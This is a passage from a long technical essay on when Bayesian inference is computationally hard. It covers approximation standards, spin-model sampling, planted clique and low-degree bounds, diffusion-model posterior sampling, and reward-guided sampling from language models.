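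This objection works against a model meant to hold for every possible input, but it is weaker than it may seem against the "as if" defense. A fast heuristic for an intractable function must go wrong on infinitely many inputs, because otherwise a finite table of corrections would turn it into a fast exact algorithm. But people may never meet any of those inputs, in which case Chater and Oaksford could be right that people behave almost exactly as the Bayesian model predicts. Van Rooij and colleagues could accept this, provided the theory eventually specifies the inputs on which the match holds, and they concede that an intractable model can be a fruitful working hypothesis until then. The two sides disagree more about what a finished theory has to include than about what brains do.

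Kwisthout and van Rooij propose that modelers who rely on approximation should define the kind of approximation they mean, name the features of the input that are assumed to be limited, prove that the approximation is tractable when those features are limited, and give evidence that they are limited in everyday life. The definition matters because "close to the best explanation" can mean nearly as probable, similar in content, or very likely to be the best one, and an explanation can be close in one sense but far off in another.

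They apply the standard to the search for what they call the most simple explanation, which is the explanation that is most probable under the largest number of combinations of unobserved background facts. Suppose a doctor must choose a diagnosis without knowing the patient's diet or family history. With their method, the doctor draws some combinations of these facts at random, works out the most probable diagnosis for each and takes a majority vote. If there are two candidates and one wins in 70% of the combinations, 38 draws are enough to identify it with 95% confidence. If it wins in only 51%, the same bound requires about 15,000 draws. The method is fast if the background facts seldom change the diagnosis, the treewidth is small and the variables have few values. Finding the winning diagnosis with certainty is intractable even under these conditions.

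This result shows that approximation can contribute to fast inference, although the 2011 letter can give the opposite impression. Neither the restriction nor the approximation is enough alone here. The same is true of the bounded-variance algorithm, since exact inference remains PP-hard even when all the table entries are close to 1/2.

The evidence that human beliefs meet such conditions is indirect. Kwisthout and van Rooij note that programs that learn networks from data generalize better when they keep treewidth small, and that people also seem to avoid reading too much into limited data. They knew of no study that had measured how often background facts change people's conclusions. Even if people think in networks of small treewidth, the world may not have that structure. In that case, a simplified model replaces the computational gap with model error. A doctor who assumes that every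 patient has exactly one of 600 diseases has only 600 terms to add up, but will misjudge patients who have two.

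## Are the problems that arise in practice hard?

The number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a counting problem is. Some enormous problems are easy because they split into small ones. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, and once ten of them are set, the other 90 split into nine groups of ten that share no clauses. For each of the 1,024 settings of the ten variables, a program can count the solutions in each group separately and multiply the nine counts, then add up the results. That takes about 9.4 million checks instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Exact model counters, programs that count the solutions of logical formulas, look for such splits after every variable they set, and they store each group's count in case the same group turns up again. The approximate counters mentioned earlier can handle formulas with almost a million variables.

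Many of these formulas describe things that engineers designed in parts, such as circuits, so the counters' success is less informative about problems in which every variable affects every other. For those problems, researchers study random inputs from a distribution they specify and try to prove when a given method works.

### When sampling is fast and when it stalls

The Ising model, which physicists use to study magnets, shows how abruptly an easy problem can become hard for a particular method. It has n variables called spins, each +1 or −1, and gives higher probability to states in which more of the interacting spins agree. In the simplest version, all pairs interact equally, and a state has probability proportional to exp(β(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / 2n). The inverse temperature β measures how strongly the spins depend on one another.

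A Markov chain can sample from this distribution by repeatedly picking a spin at random and redrawing its value given all the others. If the current average of the spins is m, the redrawn spin has an average value of about tanh(βm). For β = 0.5 and m = 0.2 that is 0.1, so the chain drifts back toward an even split, and its state soon stops depending on where it started. For β = 1.5 and the same m it is 0.29, so the majority grows until about 93% of the spins agree. With 1,000 spins and β = 1.5, an even split is only about 10⁻⁵⁰ times as probable as a 93% majority, and the chain would have to pass through an even split to get from one majority to the other. An agent that starts the chain in a state with a positive majority would report that each spin is positive with probability 0.93, although the correct probability is 0.5 by symmetry.

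The change at β = 1 is a phase transition, a sudden change in the behavior of a large system as one parameter varies smoothly. In this example it makes the chain fail but doesn't make the problem hard, because an agent can correct the samples by flipping all the spins together with probability 1/2.

No such simple repair is known if the interactions are random. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, each pair of spins has its own randomly drawn interaction, which may favor agreement or disagreement. Fast samplers exist for β up to some constant, and sampling is conditionally proven to be hard above a larger constant (summarized in Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *High-Magnetization Sampling at Low Temperatures*).

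Kumar and colleagues then show two conditions that make sampling easy in the otherwise hard region. The first is that only a small share of the spins may be positive. For every β, a simple chain samples quickly if this share is below some threshold that doesn't depend on the number of spins. At each step, the chain makes one positive spin negative and chooses a spin to make positive in its place, with the appropriate probabilities. The second condition is a strong external field, which pushes each spin individually toward one value. For an agent, the interactions correspond to dependencies between unknowns and the field to direct evidence about each one, so enough direct evidence makes sampling easy however strong the dependencies are.

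The same techniques apply to a common problem in statistics. A researcher has d possible causes of some outcome, expects about k of them to matter, and has n noisy measurements. The standard prior gives each cause an effect of exactly zero with probability 1 − k/d and otherwise draws the effect from a normal distribution. Sampling from the posterior shows how sure the researcher can be about which causes matter, but it has long been notoriously difficult computationally, and statisticians have mostly relied on heuristics.

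The best earlier method with a guarantee for few measurements needed about k³ measurements, where k is the number of relevant causes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Kumar and colleagues reduced this to about k^1.5 for random normally distributed measurements and any level of noise. With 100 relevant causes, that is a reduction from a million to 1,000. Fast methods can find a good single estimate from about k measurements, ignoring the same factors, but it is not known whether posterior sampling is also tractable with so few. At least between k^1.5 and k³ measurements, the problem was easy and only seemed hard because of the limits of the known methods.

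### A clique hidden in a random graph

For other random problems, decades of work have not closed the gap. The best studied of these is planted clique. Take a million people and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether they are friends. Then pick k people at random and make them all friends with one another. The agent sees the list of friendships and knows how it was generated, including the value of k, but doesn't know who the k people are.

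A random graph contains some cliques (groups of mutual friends) by chance. The expected number of cliques of size s is the number of groups of that size times the chance that all their coins came up "friends":

(number of groups of s people) × 2^(−s(s−1)/2)

For a million people, this gives about 130 cliques of size 33 but only about 0.0004 of size 34, so a planted clique of 40 is larger than any likely to arise by chance. In general, the largest chance clique has about 2 log₂ n members. That is just under 40 here, which is a slight overestimate because the graph is so small.

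The posterior assigns probability zero to every group of 40 that isn't a clique and equal probability to every group that is, because each clique explains the remaining coin tosses equally well. The chance that the graph contains a second clique of 40 is less than one in 10,000, so the correct posterior probability of membership is almost exactly 1 for 40 people and almost exactly 0 for everyone else. An agent that can't find the clique is left with the prior, 0.00004 for each person. Its model is correct and its evidence is sufficient, so its entire error is a computational gap.

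An exhaustive search would find the clique in about n^(log n) time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential in n. The search is still infeasible, since such a graph has about 10⁴⁴ cliques of size 20 alone.

The obvious shortcut, looking for people with unusually many friends, works only for cliques of several thousand. People outside the clique have 500,000 friends on average, with a standard deviation of 500. Belonging to a clique of 40 adds about 20 friends, which is too few to detect against that variation. Belonging to a clique of 1,000 adds about 500, but among a million people the most popular non-members have about 2,400 more friends than average.

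Spectral methods do better by combining the evidence from all pairs. They represent the friendships as a matrix, with +1 for each pair of friends and −1 for every other pair. The random part has eigenvalues (numbers that measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in particular directions) of up to about 2√n, or 2,000. The clique adds an eigenvalue that rises above this range once k exceeds √n, or 1,000. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reviews later methods. The best of the very fast ones, by Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari, repeatedly updates an estimate of each person's membership from the estimates for everyone else, and needs k to be at least √(n/e), or about 607.

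An agent can find a smaller clique by first guessing one of its members. Suppose k is 500. If the agent picks a member and keeps only that person's friends, about 500,000 people remain, including the other 499 members. The square root of 500,000 is about 707, so the clique is now about 0.71 times the square root of the population, up from 0.5, which is large enough for Deshpande and Montanari's method. One person in 2,000 is a member, so the agent needs about 2,000 tries. Each further member it has to guess raises the ratio by a factor of √2 and multiplies the number of tries by roughly √n.

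This trick finds cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √n in polynomial time, but the exponent grows as the fraction shrinks. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for cliques that grow more slowly than √n.

### Why NP-hardness doesn't settle it

Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, but this is little evidence that planted clique is hard. The proof turns formulas into graphs with a special structure that random graphs almost never have. Wein (2025) notes in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that nobody has the tools to prove problems of this kind hard assuming P ≠ NP.

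Researchers therefore rely on weaker evidence. One kind is a reduction between random problems. If planted clique is hard, so are versions of several statistical problems, including sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a direction of high variance that involves only a few of the measured variables.

In that problem too, the data can contain enough information to find an answer that no known fast method can find. Suppose it has a million variables, a million samples, and a hidden direction that involves 1,000 of the variables. By Wein's thresholds, ignoring constants, an exhaustive search can find the direction if it has about 3% more variance than the others, while the known fast methods need about 100% more.

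The other kind of evidence is a proof that a whole class of algorithms fails, but algorithms outside that class may still succeed. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe how local search gets stuck on planted clique because the states that fit the data well form separate clusters, and small steps can't cross between them. With the most natural measure of fit, local search also gets stuck when the clique is large enough for other methods to find, but a modified measure makes it work there. The statistical query model, in which an algorithm can only use averages over the data, has a similar problem. For one task with a four-dimensional array with p entries along each side, it predicts that fast algorithms need at least p³ samples, but a spectral method needs only about p².

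### Scores built from small patterns

Low-degree polynomials have made the best predictions so far of any class of algorithms. Such an algorithm computes a score by adding and multiplying entries of the data, and its degree is the largest number of entries it multiplies together. Counting friendships has degree 1, and counting triangles has degree 3.

A score can distinguish a graph with a planted clique from a random one if its average differs between the two by much more than its standard deviation. For example, the number of friendships in a random graph of a million people has a standard deviation of about 354,000. A planted clique of 5,000 people adds about 6.2 million friendships, or 18 standard deviations, but a clique of 40 adds only about 390.

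To cover all low-degree scores at once, take any small pattern of pairs, such as a triangle among three particular people, and multiply their entries of +1 and −1. In a random graph the product averages zero. In a graph with a planted clique, it is always +1 if everyone in the pattern belongs to the clique, and otherwise it still averages zero. If each person joins the clique independently with probability k/n, which is the version that theorists usually analyze, the average product for a pattern with v people is therefore (k/n)ᵛ. The best score of degree D combines all patterns of at most D pairs, and the square of the shift it can achieve, measured in standard deviations of the random graph, is

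Σ (k/n)^(2v), with one term for each pattern of at most D pairs

There are about nᵛ ways to choose v people, so each person in a pattern contributes a factor of about n × (k/n)², or k²/n. This factor is less than 1 exactly when k is less than √n. For a million people and k = 100, all the single pairs together contribute 0.00005 and all the triangles 0.0000002. For k = 5,000, the single pairs contribute 312, which is the square of the 18 standard deviations above.

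The number of different patterns on v people also matters. It grows roughly like 2^(v²/2), but overtakes the shrinking factor only when v reaches about log n. Patterns of that size have about (log n)² pairs, and they include the cliques that an exhaustive search looks for.

According to the theorem in Wein's survey, if k is n raised to a fixed power below 1/2, no polynomial of degree well below (log n / log log n)² can tell the two kinds of graph apart with even moderate reliability. Such a polynomial also cannot estimate membership with a mean squared error noticeably below k/n, the error an agent gets by reporting the prior for everyone. If the power is above 1/2, polynomials of constant degree can do both nearly perfectly.

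These statements need no assumption about P and NP. Their connection to running time is a conjecture, but a plausible one, because polynomials of degree around log n can approximate many fast algorithms. For example, suppose a matrix with a million rows has all its eigenvalues between −1 and 1, except for one of 1.1 that appears only if there is a signal. The sum of the 146th powers of the eigenvalues is then at most a million without a signal and above a million with one. That sum is a polynomial in the matrix's entries, and the power needed to detect the signal grows only with log n.

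The framework also explains an advance on planted clique from September 2026. For patterns that are trees, the number of shapes adds a factor of e per person, so the sum starts to grow once e × k²/n exceeds 1. This gives the threshold √(n/e), which Deshpande and Montanari had reached by other means. Kunisky and Mao use richer patterns, with treewidth 2, and find cliques of size 0.332√n. Their method takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, which is about n^2.25 steps, since OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent is 9/4. Kunisky and Mao had pointed out that the method would be nearly as fast as reading the graph if the exponent were 2, as many researchers expected.

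| Size of the clique among a million people | What can find it |
|---|---|
| below about 34 | nothing, because chance cliques are as large |
| 40 | exhaustive search, in about n^(log n) steps |
| 76 | Kunisky and Mao's method with guessed members, in about n^4.2 steps (previously n⁵) |
| 332 | Kunisky and Mao's method with patterns of treewidth 2, in about n^2.25 steps |
| 607 | Deshpande and Montanari's method, in about n² steps |
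| several thousand | counting each person's friends, in about n² steps |

The guarantees are for very large n, so the sizes for a million people are rough. For a million people, even n^4.2 is about 10²⁵ steps. These improvements change the constant in front of √n but don't make it easier to find cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n.

Low-degree bounds also show that detecting a pattern can be much easier than locating it. Suppose a large table of random noise contains a block, at unknown rows and columns, whose entries are slightly raised. The sum of all the entries may be enough to reveal that the block exists. Sohn and Wein (2025), in *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials*, proved that polynomials of quite high degree do hardly better than the prior at locating the block when the signal is just below the strength at which the best fast method locates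 it almost perfectly. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument that assumes the link between degree and running time. An agent in this position could be certain that the table contains a block but have almost no information about whether any particular row belongs to it.

### Where the low-degree prediction fails

The link between degree and running time has exceptions. Suppose there are 10,000 yes-or-no unknowns and 100,000 equations, each stating whether an odd or even number of three particular unknowns are true. Low-degree polynomials can't tell whether the equations have a common solution or have random right-hand sides, but ordinary elimination can. Elimination stops working if 1% of the equations are wrong, because solving for 10,000 unknowns takes at least 10,000 equations, and the chance that 10,000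 randomly chosen ones are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁴. Researchers believe that the version with errors is hard until the number of equations approaches the number of unknowns to the power 1.5, here a million, which is also where low-degree polynomials start to succeed.

Samuel Hopkins therefore conjectured in 2018 that low-degree polynomials predict the limits of fast algorithms for problems that meet certain conditions. The data without a signal must be random, the hidden structure must not favor particular labels, and the problem must stay solvable when a small fraction of the data is replaced with noise. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) presents a problem that meets these conditions and an algorithm, based on error-correcting codes, that solves it much faster than the conjecture's version for longer running times allows. That algorithm takes n^(log n) steps,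 which is more than polynomial time, so it did not refute the polynomial-time version. That version was not refuted until July 2026.

Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then refuted that too. Mao's graphs look exactly like coin tosses to anyone who examines up to about (log n)² pairs at a time, or any higher fixed power of log n with a suitable choice of code, but they are built from an algebraic rule. To detect the rule, an algorithm takes a small block of the table of friendships, multiplies entries together to make a larger table, and checks whether some of its columns are combinations of others. This almost never happens in a random graph, but it happens in Mao's graphs even after noise has replaced a small fixed fraction of the pairs, because the noise leaves enough columns unchanged. The test takes about as long as reading the graph.

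*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another example, a set of noisy equations that a polynomial-time algorithm solves, even though low-degree polynomials suggest that solving them should take exponential time. The equations lack the symmetry that Hopkins required, so they don't refute the conjecture by themselves.

All of these exceptions contain a hidden code or some other algebraic structure, and nobody has found such structure in planted clique. Still, a problem's being noisy and symmetric is no longer enough to make a low-degree bound strong evidence that it is hard. Mao concludes that a correct general conjecture would need a further condition, which nobody has yet identified. Even if Hopkins's conjecture had been true, it would not have settled planted clique, because, as Wein points out, planted clique never met its condition on noise. Replacing a small share of the friendships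 with coin tosses destroys the clique, though it leaves an unusually dense group.

The remaining evidence that these problems are hard is mostly that many people have tried and failed to find fast algorithms. That deserves less weight than it once did, since OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis after about 25 years. But planted clique has held up so far. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, November 2026), which bases an encryption scheme partly on the problem, found no polynomial-time attack in the literature on cliques asymptotically smaller than √n. The problem is probably hard, but it takes roughly n^(log n) time, which is less than exponential. Wein calls it one of the easiest of the hard problems, and many of the others seem to take exponential time.

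### Which kind of problem does an agent meet?

Wein admits that planted clique has no strong practical motivation. Researchers study it mainly because they can analyze it and relate other problems to it. Whether a real problem resembles it depends on several factors that vary widely between fields.

Whether a problem is hard depends partly on how much data there is for each unknown. Computational gaps of this kind typically appear when the number of unknowns grows along with the data. They tend not to appear in classical statistics, where the number of unknowns stays small as the sample grows. Even in high-dimensional problems, they occur only within a band of signal strengths. Below the band the evidence is insufficient for any agent, and above it a fast method works. An agent inside the band can often get out by collecting more data, and Maleki and colleagues recommend using hardness results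 this way, to decide which methods to stop trying and whether to change the problem. But an agent that needs 30 times as much data because it can't do the computation is still worse off than one that can.

The difficulty also depends on how the evidence is spread. In planted clique, seeing that two people are friends only doubles the probability that both belong to the clique, from about 1.6 in a billion to 3.2 in a billion when k is 40. Each observation is very weak evidence on its own, and it takes half a trillion of them together to identify the clique. A doctor's task is usually easier, because a single test can raise the probability of a disease tenfold and suggest which other diseases to consider.

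A small amount of direct evidence can also remove the difficulty. If someone names 20 of the 40 members, the agent only has to list the people who are friends with all 20. The list will contain the other 20 members and, on average, about one outsider. The external field in the Ising model has a similar effect. An agent that can ask questions or run experiments may therefore be able to solve problems that it could not solve from a fixed set of data.

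Wein suggests that if even an idealized version of a problem is hard, the real one is presumably harder. That is plausible when the real problem differs only by having complications, such as an uncertain model or faulty measurements. It is less convincing when the real problem also has clues that the idealized version lacks. For example, members of a real clique may live in the same town or have joined a website in the same week, and a random graph doesn't include such information.

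The record of practical success also makes inference look somewhat easier than it is, because people choose their models partly for convenience. A statistician who can't sample from the posterior over possible causes uses a heuristic or a simpler prior, and the hard problem is never recorded as a failure. Cryptographers, by contrast, deliberately look for problems in the hard range because they want to hide information.

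An honest agent is most likely to face a large gap between what its data can support and what it can feasibly compute when weak signals are spread over very many variables. Genome sequencing, for instance, can measure millions of features in each person, while the number of patients with a given disease may be in the thousands. If a trait depends on a few strong variants, simple tests will find them one at a time. If it depends on a faint pattern across hundreds of variants, none of which stands out alone, there may be enough data to identify the pattern but far too little for any fast method to find it.

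## Can a system that has learned the prior still fail to use evidence?

A program that has learned what brain scans look like can produce a new, plausible scan in seconds, but a hospital needs scans that fit one patient's measurements. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that generating outputs that fit given measurements can be infeasible even when generating plausible outputs is easy, provided that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute but takes more than polynomial time to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate, since nobody has published a polynomial-time method for recovering the primes on an ordinary computer.

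Simulating a Bayesian network by forward sampling is always fast, but conditioning it on evidence can be intractable. Dagum and Luby's proof of this relied on evidence that almost never occurs, whereas the new theorem covers the measurements an agent would typically get. The system in the theorem can also do more than simulate, because learning the prior has taught it one kind of inference.

### What a diffusion model learns

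Most image generators are diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise of various strengths to real images. For each noise level σ, the network learns the score of the noisy images, which is the direction in which the logarithm of their probability rises fastest. At a noisy image v, the score is

score(v) = (average of x given v − v) / σ²

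where x is the original image. For example, suppose x is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If v is 0.5, Bayes' rule gives a 98% probability that x was +1, so the average of x is 0.96 and the score is about 1.9, pointing towards +1.

To draw a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, following the scores. This takes polynomial time, even if the scores are slightly wrong. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proves that for data with d dimensions, the program must evaluate the scores at least about √d times in the worst case. The best known methods need about d evaluations, so for a million dimensions the number required in the worst case is between roughly a thousand and a million.

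Removing noise is Bayesian inference, with a noisy copy of the whole image as the evidence. In most applications the evidence is different:

y = Ax + noise

Here A is a known matrix with fewer rows than columns, so the measurements alone don't determine x. When a program fills in a damaged photograph, A picks out the undamaged pixels. In an MRI scanner, each measurement combines many pixels.

A trained diffusion model supplies the score of the prior, and the score of the posterior is that score plus a simple correction, Aᵀ(y − Ax)/β², where β is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. A program can follow this sum using Langevin dynamics, which takes small steps in the direction of the score and adds a little randomness to each. When the plausible images form separate clusters, however, the program can get stuck in one, like the Markov chains in earlier examples. Diffusion models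 avoid this by starting at high noise levels, where the clusters merge. But the correction is valid only when no noise has been added to the image, and at higher noise levels nobody knows a generally fast way to compute the posterior's score from the prior's.

### Hiding a one-way function in the prior

Suppose a program draws a random string of bits, s, and outputs a record containing s followed by f(s), where f is a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute but hard to invert. If an agent sees only f(s) and samples the rest of the record from the posterior, it gets a string that f maps to the observed value, so it has inverted f. For example, if each record lists two primes and their product, completing a record from the product means factoring it.

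In this version, a diffusion model might be unable to learn the prior. At medium noise levels, a noisy record could have come from many different strings, and averaging over all of them might be intractable. *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* (2025) describes a similar case, in which each matrix is made by multiplying the entries of a sparse random vector by one another. Generating such a matrix directly is trivial, but a diffusion model can do nearly as well in training as any fast algorithm could and still produce bad samples. If the records had this problem, the model might fail because it can't represent the prior, not because it can't use the evidence.

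Gupta and colleagues close the loophole by encoding f(s) so that a little noise hides it. For each bit of f(s), the record contains a number from a bell curve whose values all lie on a grid with spacing ε. If the bit is +1, the grid consists of the multiples of ε, and if it is −1, the whole grid moves by ε/2. With ε = 0.2, a bit of +1 might appear as 0.4 or −0.2, and a bit of −1 as 0.3 or −0.7. This position of the grid is its phase. The record encodes the bits of s much more robustly, as numbers close to R or −R for some large R. The scores are then easy to compute at every noise level:

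- When the noise is well above ε, the two grids look the same. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 already leaves the two densities less than one part in ten million apart. The record then looks like a list of independent numbers, and the network can compute the score one number at a time.
- When the noise is well below R, the network can read s from the signs of the first numbers and compute f(s). It then knows which grid each of the other numbers belongs to, so it can again treat them separately.

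Because R is much larger than ε, the two ranges overlap and together cover every noise level. The network computes f only in the easy direction.

The agent then measures the grid numbers with little noise, say a standard deviation of 0.01. A reading of 0.41 almost certainly comes from 0.4, so the bit is +1. The readings therefore reveal f(s), and they also determine s if f maps no other string to the same value. To invert f on a given string z, an attacker would draw a number from the right grid for each bit of z, add the noise, pass the result to a posterior sampler and read s from the signs in its output. A fast posterior sampler would therefore break the one-way function.

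The sampler only has to work for 90% of measurements, and even then one sample in ten may be off by more than 0.1. By the theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can do even this for every such prior. Training a second network specifically for these measurements wouldn't help unless the training took more than polynomial time. As in the planted clique problem, the model is correct and the evidence nearly sufficient, so the agent's error is almost entirely a computational gap. But here the gap follows from a general assumption of cryptography, while the hardness of planted clique is a conjecture about one problem.

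Rejection sampling always works here but takes time exponential in the number of measurements. Gupta and colleagues show that no method can do much better in general if some one-way function takes exponential time to invert. Under that assumption, every posterior sampler needs at least 2^(cm) steps for m measurements on some priors, where c is a positive constant. Rejection sampling takes about 2^(Cm log log d) steps on the same priors, where C is a larger constant. The log log d factor is only about 2.6 when d is a million.

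Some measurements can also make the posterior hard to sample from even when the prior is simple. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by Joan Bruna and Jiequn Han in which the prior is a row of independent fair coins. Linear measurements make the coins depend on one another, because the squared error contains a term for each pair. The posterior is then an Ising model, and no fast algorithm can sample from all such models unless NP = RP. This is a worst-case result, though, like the earlier ones for Bayesian networks.

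### Weaker guarantees and rough estimates

People reconstruct images with diffusion models every day, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the results seem decent. The prior in their paper, which they call not very "nice", may look nothing like a distribution of real images.

Parulekar and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee under mild assumptions about the prior. Their method first finds a sample that fits the measurements, ignoring the learned prior, and then runs Langevin dynamics while bringing in the prior at lower and lower noise levels. In polynomial time, its output distribution comes close to the posterior under a slightly noisy version of the prior. It also comes close to the true posterior in Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of two log-probabilities.

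Fisher divergence detects errors within a cluster well but is poor at detecting errors in how much probability each cluster gets. If two distant clusters should have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a sampler that gives them 50% each can have a divergence close to zero. The guarantee for the noisy prior limits such errors, but only relative to that prior. Parulekar and colleagues illustrate this with a prior made of vertical bars, two of which have a gap exactly at the measured height. The sampler should almost never choose those two bars, but noise fills in the gaps, so it still chooses them, though less often than the others.

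For the prior with the hidden one-way function, both guarantees can hold while the agent learns nothing. Noise erases the grids, so the posterior under the noisy prior is uniform over all strings s. An agent using this sampler would report a random string, even though its evidence determines the correct one.

Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, aim to sample from the true posterior but restrict the prior. Their basic result is for log-concave priors, which have a single peak. The method adds so much noise to the measurements that they carry almost no information, draws a sample from the prior, and then runs Langevin dynamics as it gradually removes the added noise. Each stage starts close to the distribution it needs to reach, so the method never has to rely on learned scores far from the training data.

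The distribution of real images is not log-concave, but it may be nearly so within a small region. A distribution concentrated around a circle looks like a single ridge from close up. If a conventional method can supply a rough estimate, Xun and colleagues need the prior to be well behaved only near that estimate. If some algorithm, however slow, could recover the image to within a distance r, their method can recover it to within 2r in polynomial time. The factor of 2 arises because a posterior sample and the true image are equally likely to be within r of the slow algorithm's answer, and two points both within r of a third are at most 2r apart.

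A rough estimate also makes the hard instance easy. In a simplified version with strings of zeros and ones, any two records are at least 1 apart, so an estimate within 1/3 of the true record identifies s and leaves only some Gaussian noise to sample. Xun and colleagues suggest that the whole difficulty of posterior sampling may be finding the right region. That seems right for this example, but the rough estimate already contains the inverse of f, and no fast method, including this one, can produce such an estimate from the measurements. In medical imaging, conventional reconstruction can often supply a rough estimate.

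For one important class of priors, Lee, Xu and Chi have since removed the need for a rough estimate, in *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (November 2026). Kumar and colleagues needed about k^1.5 measurements for the same problem, where k is the number of relevant causes. Lee and colleagues proved that about k are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the measurements are suitably random and the diffusion model is accurate. Their sampler blurs both the prior and the measurements and sharpens them together. The bound on its running time contains the sixth power of the number of possible causes, which is 10²⁴ for 10,000 causes, so the proof shows that the problem is tractable but does not yet give a practical guarantee.

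Other methods have a guarantee only in the limit. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that its sampler converges to the true posterior as the time steps become finer, but doesn't bound how many steps a given accuracy takes. In tests on damaged and blurred images, the sampler beat the other methods tested on most quality metrics. These metrics compare reconstructions with real images and reward realism, so a sampler can score well and still give the wrong probabilities when several different images fit the measurements.

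### Conditioning a language model

A language model also defines a prior, this time over texts, and it can sample from that prior quickly by generating one word after another. Asking for a text that satisfies some condition is then a posterior-sampling problem, with a reward in place of the likelihood:

target(text) ∝ model(text) × reward(text)

If the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else, the target is the distribution of the model's proofs given that they are correct.

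Suppose the model starts a proof with approach A 90% of the time and with approach B 10% of the time. Proofs that start with A succeed 1% of the time, and those that start with B succeed 50% of the time. Then 85% of correct proofs start with B (0.05 out of 0.059). Given such success rates for every partial text, a program could sample from the target one word at a time. But computing them requires summing over all the ways the text could continue, the same kind of sum as P(e) in Bayes' rule. In practice, people train a reward model to estimate the success rates.

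The longer the text, the more accurate these estimates must be. In a perfect reward model, the score of a partial text equals the average score of its possible next steps. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the largest deviation from this rule as a factor 1 + ε, and call ε the Bellman error. They prove that, in the worst case, any sampler's running time grows at least like (1 + ε)^(2T/3) for a text of T steps. For 1,000 steps, that expression is about 4 × 10²⁷ with a 10% error and about 2 with a 0.1% error. If the only restriction is that scores change by at most a factor of L per step, the bound becomes L^(2T/3).

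When the Bellman error is at most about 1/T, sequential Monte Carlo, a standard method, takes only polynomial time. It generates many partial texts (particles) in parallel and, after each step, tends to drop those with low scores and duplicate those with high ones. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, showed that the scores only need to be accurate on average over partial texts, in a suitable sense. Their bound allows the scores to be off by a constant factor. This tolerance is close to Zhu and Lu's condition, since an error of 1/T per step compounds over T steps to a factor of at most about 2.7.

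The bound from Golowich and colleagues also assumes that the model gives reasonable probability to every step the target favors. Even if the target makes no step more than twice as likely as the model does, and the reward model is perfect, it takes two million particles for the bound to guarantee a result within 0.1 of the target distribution for a 100-step text. Fewer may be enough, since this is only an upper bound, but they also proved that methods that look just one step ahead can need more particles as the text gets longer, even when the reward model is accurate to within a constant factor.

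No fast reward model can meet such conditions for every task. Let f be a one-way function, and suppose the reward is 1 for a string s if f(s) equals a given z, and 0 otherwise. If the program had estimates of the success rates to within any constant factor, it could tell which partial strings begin a solution. It could then build a solution bit by bit, as in the earlier proofs for satisfiability, and so invert f.

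The lower bound for approximate reward models doesn't depend on one-way functions, or even on P ≠ NP, because it is a bound on the number of queries. It assumes that a sampler gets information about the task only by generating steps from the model and querying their scores. An algorithm that can inspect the task itself, for example by solving an equation in it directly, could be much faster.

A sampler that approximates the posterior badly can still be useful for solving problems, because someone who wants one correct proof doesn't need a representative sample of correct proofs. In an experiment by Golowich and colleagues, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles solved most problems in a standard mathematics test more reliably than picking the best of 32 complete answers. But reward models that were less accurate by the theory's measure often led to more correct answers.

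### Training at test time

A system can also keep learning while it works on a single problem by updating the model's weights in response to the scores of its attempts. AlphaProof, the first AI system to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used this kind of training. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, asked when such training can reduce the number of queries.

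They proved that without such training, sampling a text of n words can take nearly n² queries if the score estimates are only accurate within a constant factor. About n queries are enough if the estimates are perfect. Thomas Hayes and Alistair Sinclair had asked in 2010 whether anyone could improve on n², and for unrestricted targets the answer is essentially no.

To represent what a system can learn from its attempts, the paper assumes that the target belongs to a known list of candidate distributions. A simple version of the algorithm works like this, for estimates that are within a factor R of the truth:

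1. The program averages all the candidates and generates a text from the average, word by word.
2. At each word, it compares the average's probability for the text so far with the estimate. If the estimate is at least 2R times as large, it discards every candidate whose probability is less than 1/R of the estimate. The true target always survives. Every survivor gives the text at least twice the average probability, so at most half of the candidates can survive.
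3. It starts again with the shorter list, until it can nearly always finish a text without such a mismatch. Then it corrects the remaining differences by rejection sampling.

A refined version needs about n√(log F) queries for F candidates if the vocabulary, the accuracy and R are fixed. For 1,000 words and a million candidates, that is about 3,700 queries, compared with the million that n² would give, ignoring other factors in both cases. The algorithm needs fewer queries as long as log F is well below n².

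The algorithm doesn't necessarily save computation, because it has to go through the whole list of candidates. A list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates adds little to the number of queries but makes the algorithm infeasible to run. Real systems update their weights by gradient steps, without listing the candidates. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi leave open whether such a method can save a similar number of queries and run in feasible time.

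## How far can trained networks stand in for explicit inference?

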